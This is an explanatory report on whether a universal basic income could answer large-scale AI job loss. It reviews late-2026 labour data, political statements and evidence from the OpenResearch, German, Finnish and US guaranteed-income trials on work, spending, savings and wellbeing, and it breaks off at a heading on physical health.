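# Universal basic income as a response to large-scale AI job loss: what pilots and simulations show, and whether it would be enough

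## What is a universal basic income, and why is it proposed for AI job loss?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test and no duty to work. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence. In 1797, Thomas Paine argued that landowners owe the community rent, and proposed a grant for every young adult, funded by an inheritance tax. In 1962, the economist Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax, which is similar to UBI. Andrew Yang ran for the 2020 Democratic nomination for US president on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen. No country pays a UBI that people could live on. The idea is back in politics because most households live on wages, and some of the people who build AI expect it to do much of the work people are now paid to do.

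The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an association of researchers and advocates, defines basic income by five features in a standard definition printed beside its articles, such as Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work* (2026). The payment is universal, so rich and poor alike receive it. It is individual, so each member of a couple receives a separate payment and keeps it if they split up. It is regular, which excludes a one-off grant. It is unconditional, so nobody has to look for work or prove need. It is paid in cash, which people can spend as they like, rather than in vouchers or services. The definition does not set the amount, which may be enough to meet basic needs on its own (a full basic income) or less than that (a partial one). Much of the disagreement about UBI is between people who have different amounts in mind.

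Two other policies are often called universal basic income. A guaranteed income, which most "UBI pilots" test, is regular unconditional cash for a selected group, usually people on low incomes. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Stanford count of 163 such programmes in the United States, 41 of them active. A negative income tax pays the most to people with no earnings, and the payment shrinks as earnings rise. The table uses $12,000 a year, or $1,000 a month, for all three policies. The income limit and withdrawal rate are illustrative.

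| Yearly earnings | Universal basic income | Guaranteed income (only for people earning under $30,000) | Negative income tax (shrinks by 50 cents per dollar earned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |

The table leaves out the taxes that pay for the UBI, which makes it look far more generous than the negative income tax. Suppose the government funds the UBI with a flat 50% tax on earnings. The person on $20,000 receives $12,000, pays $10,000 and ends up $2,000 ahead, the same as under the negative income tax. The person on $60,000 receives $12,000 and pays $30,000, a net loss of $18,000. A negative income tax with the same 50% rate on everything above $24,000 would also take $18,000. This is why the gross cost of a UBI (everything paid out) can be several times its net cost, which subtracts the extra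 tax recipients pay and the savings from benefits the UBI replaces.

The two policies do differ in timing. A UBI is paid before anyone checks what the recipient earned that month. Under a negative income tax, the tax office has to check first, and that delay matters to someone who has just lost their job.

### How a payment can change work

Suppose the person in the table who earns $20,000 works 1,000 hours a year at $20 an hour. If an outside donor gives her $12,000, her income rises to $32,000 and her hourly pay stays the same. She may choose to work less because she can now afford to, which economists call the income effect. Under the negative income tax, her income rises only to $22,000, and an extra hour of work leaves her $10 better off instead of $20, because the payment shrinks as she earns more. She now gives up less money by taking an hour off, and the resulting pull towards working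 less is called the substitution effect. A tax-funded UBI produces the income effect through the payment and the substitution effect through the tax. A pilot that hands out donated money without a new tax can measure only the income effect.

To compare studies of different payments, researchers often use the income elasticity of employment, which is the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in income. For example, in a town where everyone has an income of $20,000 and half the people have jobs, giving each person $12,000 would raise incomes by 60%. If the share of people with jobs then fell by 3 percentage points, from 50% to 47%, the town would lose 6% of its jobs, and the elasticity would be −6 divided by 60, or −0.1.

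Economists usually count such a fall in working hours as a drawback of the policy. How serious it is depends on whether employers still want those hours, and people can make very different assumptions about this when they talk about "AI job loss."

### Three scenarios

The mildest scenario is temporary unemployment, in which AI removes some jobs, others appear, and people need months or a few years to move between them. Andrea Nahles, who heads Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects something like this, with 800,000 German jobs lost to AI within 15 years and a similar number created, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nahles* (2026). A basic income would then only have to support people until they found new work. A payment of $12,000 would do this poorly for a well-paid worker, since it would replace just 20% of a $60,000 salary. It would do more for people whom unemployment insurance misses.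 The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that unemployment benefits depend on a record of past employment, which young people and the long-term unemployed often lack.

Lasting job loss for a sizeable minority is a harder case. If one American worker in five, or about 33 million people, lost paid work for good, their payments would have to run for years and come close to a full basic income, unless part-time earnings or other benefits topped them up. The other four fifths would still earn taxable wages, but they would also receive the payment. For every dollar that went to displaced workers, four would go to people who still had jobs, and the government would have to recover most of that through taxes.

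The third scenario is the loss of most paid work. The payment would then be most households' main income, so a partial basic income would leave them poor. Wages could no longer fund it, so the money would have to come from profits, land or AI systems. It would matter much less if the payment discouraged people from working, because employers would need few workers.

Which scenario is most likely depends partly on whether AI resembles earlier machines. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks it does not, and has called AI "a general labor substitute for humans". If he is right, AI can also learn the jobs that displaced workers would move to. The economist Ryan Bourne counters with the theory of comparative advantage in *Debatable* (2026), a comment piece for the libertarian Cato Institute. Even if machines are better at everything, their capacity is limited, so it makes economic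 sense to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave the remaining tasks to people. The theory implies that people will find useful work, but it does not guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on, and the case for a basic income could rest on that possibility alone.

### The labour market in late 2026

So far, the official US figures do not show mass displacement. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, as Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force, and statisticians count people as unemployed only while they are looking for a job. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 people in the month and 1 million over the year. The share of adults in work was 59.3%, according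 to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

AI's part in this is hard to see. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* pointed to high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to slow hiring. Spending on AI also creates jobs, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job have one. He may be right if those who left had stopped wanting work, but the headline figures don't separate contented early retirees from people who gave up.

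Counts of layoffs blamed on AI seem more direct. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In November, employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts, 28% of the total. From January to November, they cited it for 142,393, which was 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier. The Chinese financial portal 中财网 relayed these figures from the firm's report in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The eleven-month AI total is fewer than one in every thousand American workers. Meanwhile, announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41%, to 692,510, and hiring plans rose, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).

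The attribution is also weak. Employers supply the reason, and "AI" sounds better to investors than falling sales. BIEN, which wants governments to act quickly, concedes in a 2026 essay that companies have every incentive to attribute ordinary cost-cutting to AI. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support the employers' claims. The monthly count fell from 38,579 in May to roughly 1,300 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. A handful of large corporate announcements would explain such swings better than a steady replacement of workers by software. Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30%, for example, runs to 2030. However, Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports a notable change in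 November. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said that consumer-goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI.

The count can also be too low, because a firm that stops hiring juniors announces nothing. The better evidence of an AI effect is in this junior hiring. Anthropic's researchers found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but tentative signs that workers aged 22 to 25 were entering them at lower rates. BIEN and Bourne both cite this research, to support opposing arguments. In Germany, the Institute for Employment Research similarly concluded in October that AI had not yet eliminated a notable number of jobs, according to n-tv's *IAB-Studie* (2026). Experts at a German parliamentary hearing in September said that AI was, for now, changing jobs more than destroying them, according to the Bundestag's *Experten sehen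 in Künstlicher Intelligenz keinen „Jobkiller“* (2026).

Workers can become worse off without losing their jobs. Hourly wages in the United States rose by 3% over the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7%. International Business Times reported in December 2026, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. AI is one of several possible explanations. Whatever the cause, this share is more directly relevant to UBI than the unemployment rate, because it measures how much of the country's income already reaches people other than through a job.

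Forecasts differ widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation, meaning that an earlier date is about as likely as a later one. Nahles expects almost no net job loss over roughly the same period as Erdil. The forecasts differ partly because Patel's date is for what AI can do, and employers may take years to reorganise around it. Jean (2026), in *Universal Basic Income*, cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 89% of managers had seen no measurable change in productivity over three years.

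### What governments have said

No government has committed to a UBI in response to AI job loss, but senior politicians have begun to take the idea seriously. In late January 2026, Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, told the Financial Times that the country would have to "soft-land those industries that go away" with some sort of UBI and retraining. Rogelberg took this to mean that the government was weighing the policy, but the Guardian's *Universal basic income could be used to soften hit from AI* reported that UBI was not official policy.

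Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has gone further than Chancellor Friedrich Merz in considering a basic income. *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026) reports that in October he was still considering one as an answer to AI's disruption of the labour market. He also expects strong growth from AI and a harder start in working life for the young, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026). Both men belong to the conservative CDU, which officially rejects a basic income. On 2 November a journalist asked Merz whether Germany would need one if AI consumed jobs. He replied that he had always been reserved about the idea and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change working life so fundamentally that the country would have to think about many such questions in the coming years. The headline of Walsroder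 Zeitung's report, *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*, presents this as a hint of sympathy, but Merz only declined to rule a basic income out.

### Is the debate premature?

Bourne thinks all this is too early. He says Elon Musk's call for a "universal high income" belongs to a future that is still conjecture, and that it is fruitless to debate an unaffordable new entitlement for "a labor-market apocalypse we haven't yet seen". He puts the cost of $1,000 a month for every American at $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. That figure doesn't subtract what people would pay back in tax. Unemployment was 4.3% when he wrote in April and is lower now, so his point about it has held up.

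Jean, chief economist of the Canadian financial group Desjardins, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Paying for a UBI out of AI's gains requires that the gains be large and lasting, that governments can tax them, that countries stop undercutting one another's tax rates, and that compensating displaced workers does not use up the whole surplus. Jean sees little sign yet of even the large gains. Mass displacement could happen without them, because a firm can replace its staff with software that is only slightly cheaper, which eliminates jobs but creates little new wealth to tax.

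Advocates reply that the income has to be in place before it is needed. Kirsten Herrmann of the German basic income group Mein Grundeinkommen makes this argument, and Mureithi endorses it. BIEN adds that the harm may come through fewer junior openings and lower freelance rates, which unemployment insurance was not designed to cover. In Semafor, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress, proposed a compromise called an "AI Dividend". It would be written into law now as an "insurance policy", and payments would start automatically once the economy crossed set thresholds. This answers much of Bourne's objection, because the policy would cost little until payments began. The choice of threshold would matter a great deal. In November 2026 the US lost jobs while its unemployment rate fell, so a trigger based on that rate alone would have registered an improvement.

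The advocates' practical argument for deciding early is much weaker than their argument about funding. Around ninety countries and regions introduced temporary cash payments during the COVID-19 pandemic, so governments can send out money quickly when they have to. But they did so for a short time and without first settling who would pay in the long run, and a permanent payment needs a permanent source of money. Marinescu worries, as Rogelberg reports, that the people who gain from AI will ask afterwards why they should pay for everyone else's problems. Nobody yet knows exactly who the winners will be, which makes it easier to agree now on a share for the losers.

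## Do people work less when they receive a basic income?

A permanent payment costs the government more if recipients cut back on taxable work. The best evidence on whether they do comes from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by lot to a treatment group or a control group and can therefore attribute later differences to the payment. The three most informative trials in rich countries all paid selected groups: low-income Americans, single Germans who mostly had jobs, and unemployed Finns. None produced a mass exit from work, but the American recipients worked somewhat less, and the German results are compatible with a similar drop.

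### The OpenResearch trial

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, ran the American trial. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports on its 3,000 participants in and around Dallas and Chicago. They were aged 21 to 40, and their household income in 2019 was at most three times the federal poverty line. Average household income was about $29,900 a year. The organisers excluded people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing, who might have lost that support.

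Most participants joined after receiving a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month. Everyone started on $50. A lottery then raised the payment to $1,000 a month for 1,000 of them, from November 2020 to October 2023, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50. Starting everyone on $50 gave people who would lose interest early time to drop out before the lottery, and continuing the $50 gave the control group a small reason to keep answering questions. After two and a half years of payments, 96% still answered the main survey. The researchers also obtained employers' earnings reports to state unemployment insurance offices for participants who agreed, and asked people to keep 24-hour diaries on a phone app.

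The money was a gift from non-profit organisations, so the trial measures the income effect alone.

Over the period, the share of people with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower in the treatment group than in the control group, where it was 63%. The 95% interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, is a fall of between 0.8 and about 7.4 points. The estimate combines surveys, which alone show a gap of 2.3 points, with employers' records, which alone show a gap of 6.6. The records leave out freelance and gig work, so recipients who left a payroll job for such work would look jobless, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that this had happened.

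"Fall" here means that employment rose slightly less among recipients, who got an extra $950 a month, than in the control group. In the surveys, employment rose from 59% before the payments to an average of 74% during them in the control group, and from 58% to about 72% among recipients. Both groups were recovering from the pandemic, because the trial began in its first year and continued into a strong job market.

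Recipients also worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group, which averaged 30 hours (counting people without jobs as working zero). The reduction measured from the diaries was almost the same, at 1.4 hours. Most of the reduction came from people who left their main job, which doesn't fit well with the popular idea that cash mainly lets exhausted people drop a second job. Low-paid American jobs often have fixed hours, so someone who wants to work 10% less may have to either keep working full hours or quit.

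The payment raised household income by about 40%, and employment was 7% lower than it would have been without it, so the income elasticity of employment was roughly −0.18.

#### From the payment to the cents

Recipients got $950 a month more than the control group, which received $50 a month. That difference comes to $11,400 a year. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's, so they gave up 16 cents of other income for every extra dollar they received. For the whole household, the reduction was about $3,200, or 28 cents per dollar. Households therefore ended up with 72 cents more income for each extra dollar, having given up the other 28 cents in exchange for more time outside work.

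The household figure is less certain than the figure for recipients' own income. When people were asked for a single total, their reported household income was $4,300 lower, or 38 cents per dollar of transfer. But the same kind of question had overstated the loss in recipients' own income, giving $2,400 instead of the $1,800 based on itemised questions and employers' records. Vivalt and colleagues therefore reduced the household figure in the same proportion. This correction is sensible, but it assumes that people misjudge their partner's income in the same way as their own.

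Partners account for much of the difference between 16 and 28 cents. Participants and their partners together worked 2.5 fewer hours a week, nearly twice the reduction among participants alone. A third of participants lived with a partner at the start. If that share held, partners worked about three and a half fewer hours a week on average, a large response to money paid to someone else. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they tested. If the effect is real, a pilot that measures only recipients' work will miss nearly half of the reduction in hours.

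#### What people did with the time

Recipients spent the largest share of their extra time on leisure, followed by travel other than commuting and a mixed category of other activities. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or self-improvement. They also found no improvement in job quality, which they measured with 35 questions on pay, security, training, discrimination and daily life at work, although supporters of basic income often hope the money will let people hold out for a better job. They could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. More recipients looked for a job, but they sent fewer applications.

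Recipients became more interested in starting a business but were not significantly more likely to start one. Participants in their twenties seem to have spent a little more time in education, which could explain why they reduced their work more than older participants did, but both results are uncertain.

The work gap widened after the first year and then narrowed towards the end, when recipients searched harder for jobs because the money was about to stop. A permanent payment has no such deadline, and a three-year trial cannot show whether people receiving one would work less and less over time or eventually settle at a stable level.

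Whether the lost hours are a harm depends partly on one's values. Vivalt and colleagues note that recipients chose to use part of the money for free time, and conclude that "time away from work is something they prize highly". They add that this holds for the kind of jobs participants could get.

### The German trial

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger payment on far fewer people in Germany. The campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen paid 107 people €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from June 2021, and the researchers compared them with 1,580 people who received only small fees for completing surveys. There were so few recipients because private donations funded the payments.

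More than 2 million people applied. Those eligible were aged 21 to 40, lived alone, took home between €1,100 and €2,600 a month and were not on long-term unemployment benefit. About 94% already had paid work. Bernhard and colleagues explain in a supplement that the organisers invited equal numbers of supporters and opponents of basic income to the first survey, and that the researchers left out 15 recipients who had agreed to talk to journalists. The researchers then sorted applicants into blocks of 32 similar people and drew two recipients from each. Comparing people within a block removes some chance differences, which helps because the treatment group is small.

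Social security records showed almost no difference in employment. The estimate was a fall of 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.2 points to a rise of 4.6.

That interval rules out one worker in ten quitting, but not a fall of 4.1 points, the American result. The two estimates differ by 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Bernhard and colleagues go too far when they write that "nobody entered unemployment because of the basic income", because the average would also be close to zero if a few recipients had left work and a few others had found it.

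The comparison changes when the payments are measured relative to income. The German payment was worth about 62% of recipients' take-home pay. If employment had responded with the American elasticity of −0.18, it would have fallen by 11%, or roughly 10 points, and the German data rule that out. Relative to the size of the payment, the German recipients therefore seem to have been less inclined to leave a job than the Americans. Most were in steady work, averaging 38 hours a week, and three years of payments would give them little reason to give up a career.

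Recipients in the German trial may have cut their hours instead. They reported working 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, the same difference as in the American trial. The American trial had nearly ten times as many recipients, so it could distinguish that difference from zero. The German trial could not, as its interval runs from 3.3 fewer hours to 0.6 more. The two trials therefore don't show that Americans cut their hours more than Germans did. The German records also show full-time work falling by 5 percentage points and part-time work rising by 3, although neither change is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

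As in America, the money did not lead people to better jobs. German recipients spent less time looking for a new job and sent about one application every six months, compared with one and a half in the control group. Slightly more were in training or education, but the 2.6 percentage point increase has a standard error of 2.7, so it could be due to chance.

### Finland and the older American experiments

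Both of those trials added cash to what people already had. In 2017 and 2018, Finland's government instead replaced the minimum unemployment benefit with a basic income for 2,000 randomly chosen recipients. They got €560 a month, roughly what they were already receiving after tax. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) analysed the results. Participation was compulsory, so the sample was not limited to people who volunteered.

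Recipients were better off than ordinary claimants only if they found a job, because they kept the basic income while an ordinary claimant would have lost benefit as earnings rose. For someone taking a job that paid €2,000 a month, taxes and lost benefits would on average have taken 65.5% of earnings under the old system, leaving a gain of €690 from working. Under the basic income they took 42.5%, leaving €1,150. Recipients also no longer had to look for work to receive the money, so the government was testing this change together with the stronger financial incentive to work.

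In the first year, recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group, which averaged 49 days. The 95% interval runs from 2.3 fewer days to 5.4 more. Letting unemployed people keep their benefit neither made them work less nor got many of them into jobs. Most recipients kept using employment services they could have skipped. Verho and colleagues think this was mainly because the services came with extra money.

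Many participants had been out of work for a long time, and a third had only a basic education. The financial gain was largest at wages that some of them had little chance of earning. In the second year, the difference grew to 6.6 days and became statistically significant. But in January 2018 the government tightened the rules for unemployment benefit, which affected the control group differently from the recipients, so nobody can separate the effect of the basic income from that of the new rules.

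The Finnish government had also meant to include people with jobs. It dropped them mainly because the tax authority could not adapt its systems in time and ministers, for political reasons, did not want to delay the trial. This trial is the only one of the three that started with people out of work, but they poorly represent workers such as an accountant who has just lost a job to AI.

One model for the Finnish design was the negative income tax experiments that the US government funded between 1968 and 1982 in New Jersey and Pennsylvania; rural Iowa and North Carolina; Gary, Indiana; and Seattle and Denver. Researchers gave low-income families different guarantees and withdrawal rates, so economists could estimate the income and substitution effects separately. According to Verho and colleagues' summary, participants, most of whom had jobs, worked less, and women cut back more than men.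 Some early analyses also suggested that the payments broke up marriages, but Vivalt and colleagues found no such effect in the OpenResearch trial.

Like the OpenResearch study, these experiments found that people worked less. The size of the reduction is a weak guide to the effect of a modern basic income, because the payments shrank as people earned more, which discouraged work in a way that a flat payment does not, and because far fewer married women had careers at the time.

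### Why two reviews of the American pilots disagree

Dozens of American cities ran guaranteed income pilots around the time of the OpenResearch trial, and two 2026 reviews reached very different conclusions about them. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a paper for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. By comparison, the negative income tax experiments had 8,700 participants. Only 52 of the 122 had published results for individuals, and just 30 were randomised trials that reported employment.

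Across those 30, the average effect was a 0.8-percentage-point rise in employment, but in the four largest it was a 3.2-point fall. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". The memo covers more than 40 pilots and comes from an advocacy group that had paid for some of the early pilots.

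#### Small samples

The table gives the four largest pilots in Corinth and Mayhew's review and the two most extreme results among the other 26.

| Pilot | Recipients | Effect on the share with a job (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4.0 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | +0.2 |
| OpenResearch | 1,000 | −4.1 |
| Compton, California | 695 | −5.0 |
| Denver | 402 | +20.0 |
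| Montgomery County, Maryland | 200 | −18.9 |

A pilot in Denver found that payments raised employment by 20 percentage points, while one in Montgomery County found that they lowered it by 19. Similar payments are unlikely to have had such different effects, and small samples are the most likely reason for much of the gap. A typical pilot had about 150 recipients and 175 people in the control group. If half the people in each group would have a job anyway, chance alone can leave the groups 11 points apart. A pilot of that size is unlikely to detect an effect of 4 points, and it may well report one in the wrong direction.

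The average of +0.8 gives each pilot the same weight, so 100 people in Columbia, South Carolina, count as much as 3,202 in Los Angeles. Weighting the 30 results by number of recipients changes the average to −0.4. Neither average is very reliable, because the first largely reflects noise and the second gets nearly a third of its weight from Los Angeles, whose pilot had its own problems.

#### People who stopped answering

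The worst of these problems was attrition, the share of participants who drop out or stop answering. The Los Angeles researchers lost 55% of their original sample. Attrition averaged 37% across the 26 pilots for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it.

Dropout can bias a pilot's results if the people who stay differ between the two groups, whereas random dropout only makes the results less precise. Suppose a pilot starts with 100 people in each group and the payment has no effect on employment, so half of each group has a job at the end. Only 63 people in each group answer the final survey. If 35 of the recipients who answer have jobs, against 32 in the control group, the pilot will report an employment gain of nearly 5 percentage points. This false gain comes from just three extra replies from people with jobs, yet it is larger than the effect in the OpenResearch trial.

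Almost all of the pilots measured work only through surveys. In the OpenResearch trial, surveys showed only about a third of the decline in work that appeared in employers' records, even though hardly anyone dropped out of the trial. Results from survey-only pilots could therefore understate the reduction in work, although employers' records have gaps too.

How employment is defined also complicates the results. The Baltimore pilot, for example, counted unpaid work at home as employment, and Corinth and Mayhew could not separate it from paid work.

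#### The pandemic

Every pilot in the review ended after COVID-19 arrived, and the last began in December 2023. Many recipients also received stimulus cheques, larger child tax credits or extra unemployment benefit. Control groups received these too, so the comparison remains fair, but an extra $500 may matter less to someone who has just received a government cheque. Corinth and Mayhew found no clear pattern by date. The OpenResearch results depend mostly on data from 2022 and 2023, so the unusually strong demand for low-paid workers after the lockdowns is a bigger concern there than the lockdowns themselves.

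When employers are short of staff, a job stays empty after someone leaves it. If AI makes jobs scarce, someone else will take it, so total employment will fall by less than a trial would suggest. Corinth and Mayhew themselves doubt that the pilots can predict behaviour in a labour market that AI has transformed.

#### Counting programmes with gains

The Economic Security Project reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes with relevant findings, but it does not average the effects. It also mixes results from randomised trials with before-and-after figures and participants' own accounts. If the payments had no effect, about half of the programmes would still show some increase by chance. Corinth and Mayhew's list, which covers any paid work and compares recipients with a control group, has 13 increases, 15 decreases and two effects of zero.

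Before-and-after figures are especially misleading for these years. The memo reports that employment rose from 37% to 66% during a pilot in Seattle, and from 49% to 63% in Saint Paul between the start of the pilot and six months after it ended. But people often sign up for help when things are going badly, and the American job market was recovering, so employment could have risen without the payments. In the OpenResearch trial, the share of recipients with a job rose by about 14 points, but the control group's share rose by even more, so a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly credited the payments with raising employment.

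Results also depend on which outcome is measured. According to the memo, full-time work among recipients in Ithaca, New York, rose by 10 percentage points over twelve months. Corinth and Mayhew record an effect of zero there, because they look at whether people had any job and subtract the change in the control group. These findings can both be true, since some recipients may have moved from part-time to full-time work, which would be a benefit that the employment rate doesn't measure.

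The memo's claim about caregiving is harder to defend. It says that in nearly every study where people cut their hours, they gave the time to their children and families, citing the OpenResearch trial's finding that single parents were 18% less likely to hold two jobs and spent more time with their children. But among all participants in the trial, Vivalt and colleagues found that most of the reduction in hours came from people's main jobs and that time spent on childcare did not rise.

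The Economic Security Project's mechanism is plausible, since cash can pay for a car repair or a babysitter that someone may need to take a job. An average effect near zero could therefore include some people who worked more because of the cash and others who chose to work less. However, OpenResearch participants reported no significant reduction in such barriers to work, even with $1,000 a month.

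Corinth and Mayhew's figure for the four largest pilots is more credible than the overall average or the count of gains, but it averages only four results. One is from the Los Angeles pilot, which had missing participants, and another is from Chelsea, where payments lasted only nine months. The main evidence for a modest fall in work is the OpenResearch trial, which had a large sample, few dropouts and data from employers' records. It is a better guide than the other 29 pilots combined, at least for young Americans on low incomes.

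### What the lost work costs the public budget

When recipients earn less, they also pay less tax, which adds to the government's cost. Vivalt and colleagues estimate the lost tax at about 4 cents per dollar paid out, so a payment of $12,000 a year would cost about $12,480. The loss is small, and mostly payroll tax, because low-income Americans pay little income tax.

In the German trial, the government lost about €94 a month for each recipient, or nearly 8% of the €1,200 payment (Bernhard and colleagues round this to 7.5%). It collected €49 less in social insurance contributions and €42 less in income tax, and paid €3 more in unemployment benefit. The estimate is very uncertain because the trial had so few recipients, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 19 cents per euro paid out to a gain of 3 cents.

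The German government lost more per unit of payment than the American government did, even though recipients' earnings seem to have fallen by less. Employers in Germany spent about €145 a month less on each recipient's pay and contributions, or 12 cents for every euro of basic income. The state would have taken €91 (63%) of that money. In the American trial, the government's share of the lost earnings was at most a quarter. The budget loss from a drop in work depends heavily on how much tax people were paying on that work.

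When people work less, a basic income funded by wage taxes loses some of its funding. In the OpenResearch trial, households lost 28 cents of earnings for each dollar they were given. Under the flat 50% tax used as an example earlier, that would cost the government 14 cents in tax revenue instead of 4. The loss would be larger if the higher tax also discouraged people from working.

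## How do living standards change for people who receive one?

Households in the OpenResearch trial worked less, but their income still rose by about 72 cents for every extra dollar they received. They seem to have spent most of it on ordinary living costs. In the first year they were also less stressed and less likely to go short of food, but those gains soon faded, and after three years of payments recipients were no healthier or wealthier than the control group. In the German trial, recipients' mental health improved much more and was still better 18 months after the payments stopped.

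### Spending and food

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenResearch recipients reported spending $310 a month more than the control group. Food, rent and transport made up more than half of the increase. Spending also varied less from month to month. The largest percentage increase was in gifts and loans to family and charity, which rose by a quarter, or $22 a month.

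The $310 is only a third of the extra $950 that recipients got. Another 22 cents of each dollar replaced lost earnings (an earlier estimate than the 28 cents given above), and savings minus debts did not grow. That leaves 47 cents unaccounted for, most of which Bartik and colleagues think was spending that people failed to report, as is common in such surveys. If they are right, recipients spent about 81 cents of each dollar. This is plausible, but the researchers had to infer what happened to almost half of the money.

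Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income In The Wild*, found almost no sign in four rigorous American trials that recipients spent the cash on alcohol or drugs, which critics often worry about. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial, for example, spent about $13 a month more on alcohol, tobacco, marijuana and gambling combined. Landry wrote the review for the Jain Family Institute, a research group that supports guaranteed income.

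Spending rose by about $150 a month in two of the other trials, in Chelsea and among low-income mothers. The exception is the Compton Pledge, which paid low-income households an average of about $500 a month for two years (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2024, *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income*). Its recipients reported spending $300 a month less than the control group. They may have paid off debts instead, but the debt figures are too imprecise to confirm this.

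Recipients spent more on food, but their food security (reliable access to enough food) improved only temporarily. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found a large improvement in the first year of the OpenResearch trial and none by the end. In Chelsea the improvement lasted only a few months, although recipients continued to eat more fresh vegetables, meat and fish.

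Older research is more encouraging. *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty-related outcomes in high-income countries* (Rizvi, Kearns and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, covers 27 studies of ten experiments. Food insecurity fell by 0.41 and 0.57 standard deviations in the two studies that measured it. If 100 people stood in order from least to most food-secure, an improvement of 0.41 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to about 66th place.

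Rizvi and colleagues also found improvements in life satisfaction, mental distress and how people felt about their finances, but not in overall physical health. Of the 27 studies, 25 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, mostly because participants dropped out or because of how researchers analysed and reported the results. None of the 27 reported whether the payments lifted people above an official poverty line. The review's search ended in 2022, before the results of the OpenResearch and German trials came out, and those trials deserve more weight.

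### Savings, debt and housing

Before the OpenResearch payments began, the typical participant had less than $1,000 in savings and a net worth of about zero. The payments raised recipients' financial assets by $1,000 to $2,300, but their debts rose by a similar amount, partly because some took out car loans. Bartik and colleagues estimate that recipients' net worth ended up about $1,000 lower than the control group's. The estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a gain of more than $5,700, a sixth of the $34,200 that recipients were paid beyond what the control group got. Credit scores rose by only six points, and recipients did not miss fewer debt payments.

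Recipients rated their financial health higher at first, but the difference had disappeared by the third year. By then they knew the payments would soon end, and many had few other resources.

The German recipients saved €455 a month more than the control group, over a third of the €1,200 payment, according to *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025). If they kept all of it, they had about €16,000 extra when the payments ended, which is more than a year of basic income. They also gave an extra €89 a month to charity, friends and relatives.

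Recipients of the American payments were about 4 percentage points more likely than the control group to change neighbourhood, but no more likely to own a home. Families with children moved to neighbourhoods that were no better on most measures, though they tended to have more schools and daycare centres nearby. In Chelsea, where payments came during the worst of the pandemic, recipients moved less often. Landry considers both the increase and the decrease in moving good, because the money let people leave when they wanted to and stay when they might otherwise have had to go. In Compton, recipients thought they were much less likely to face eviction.

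### Physical health

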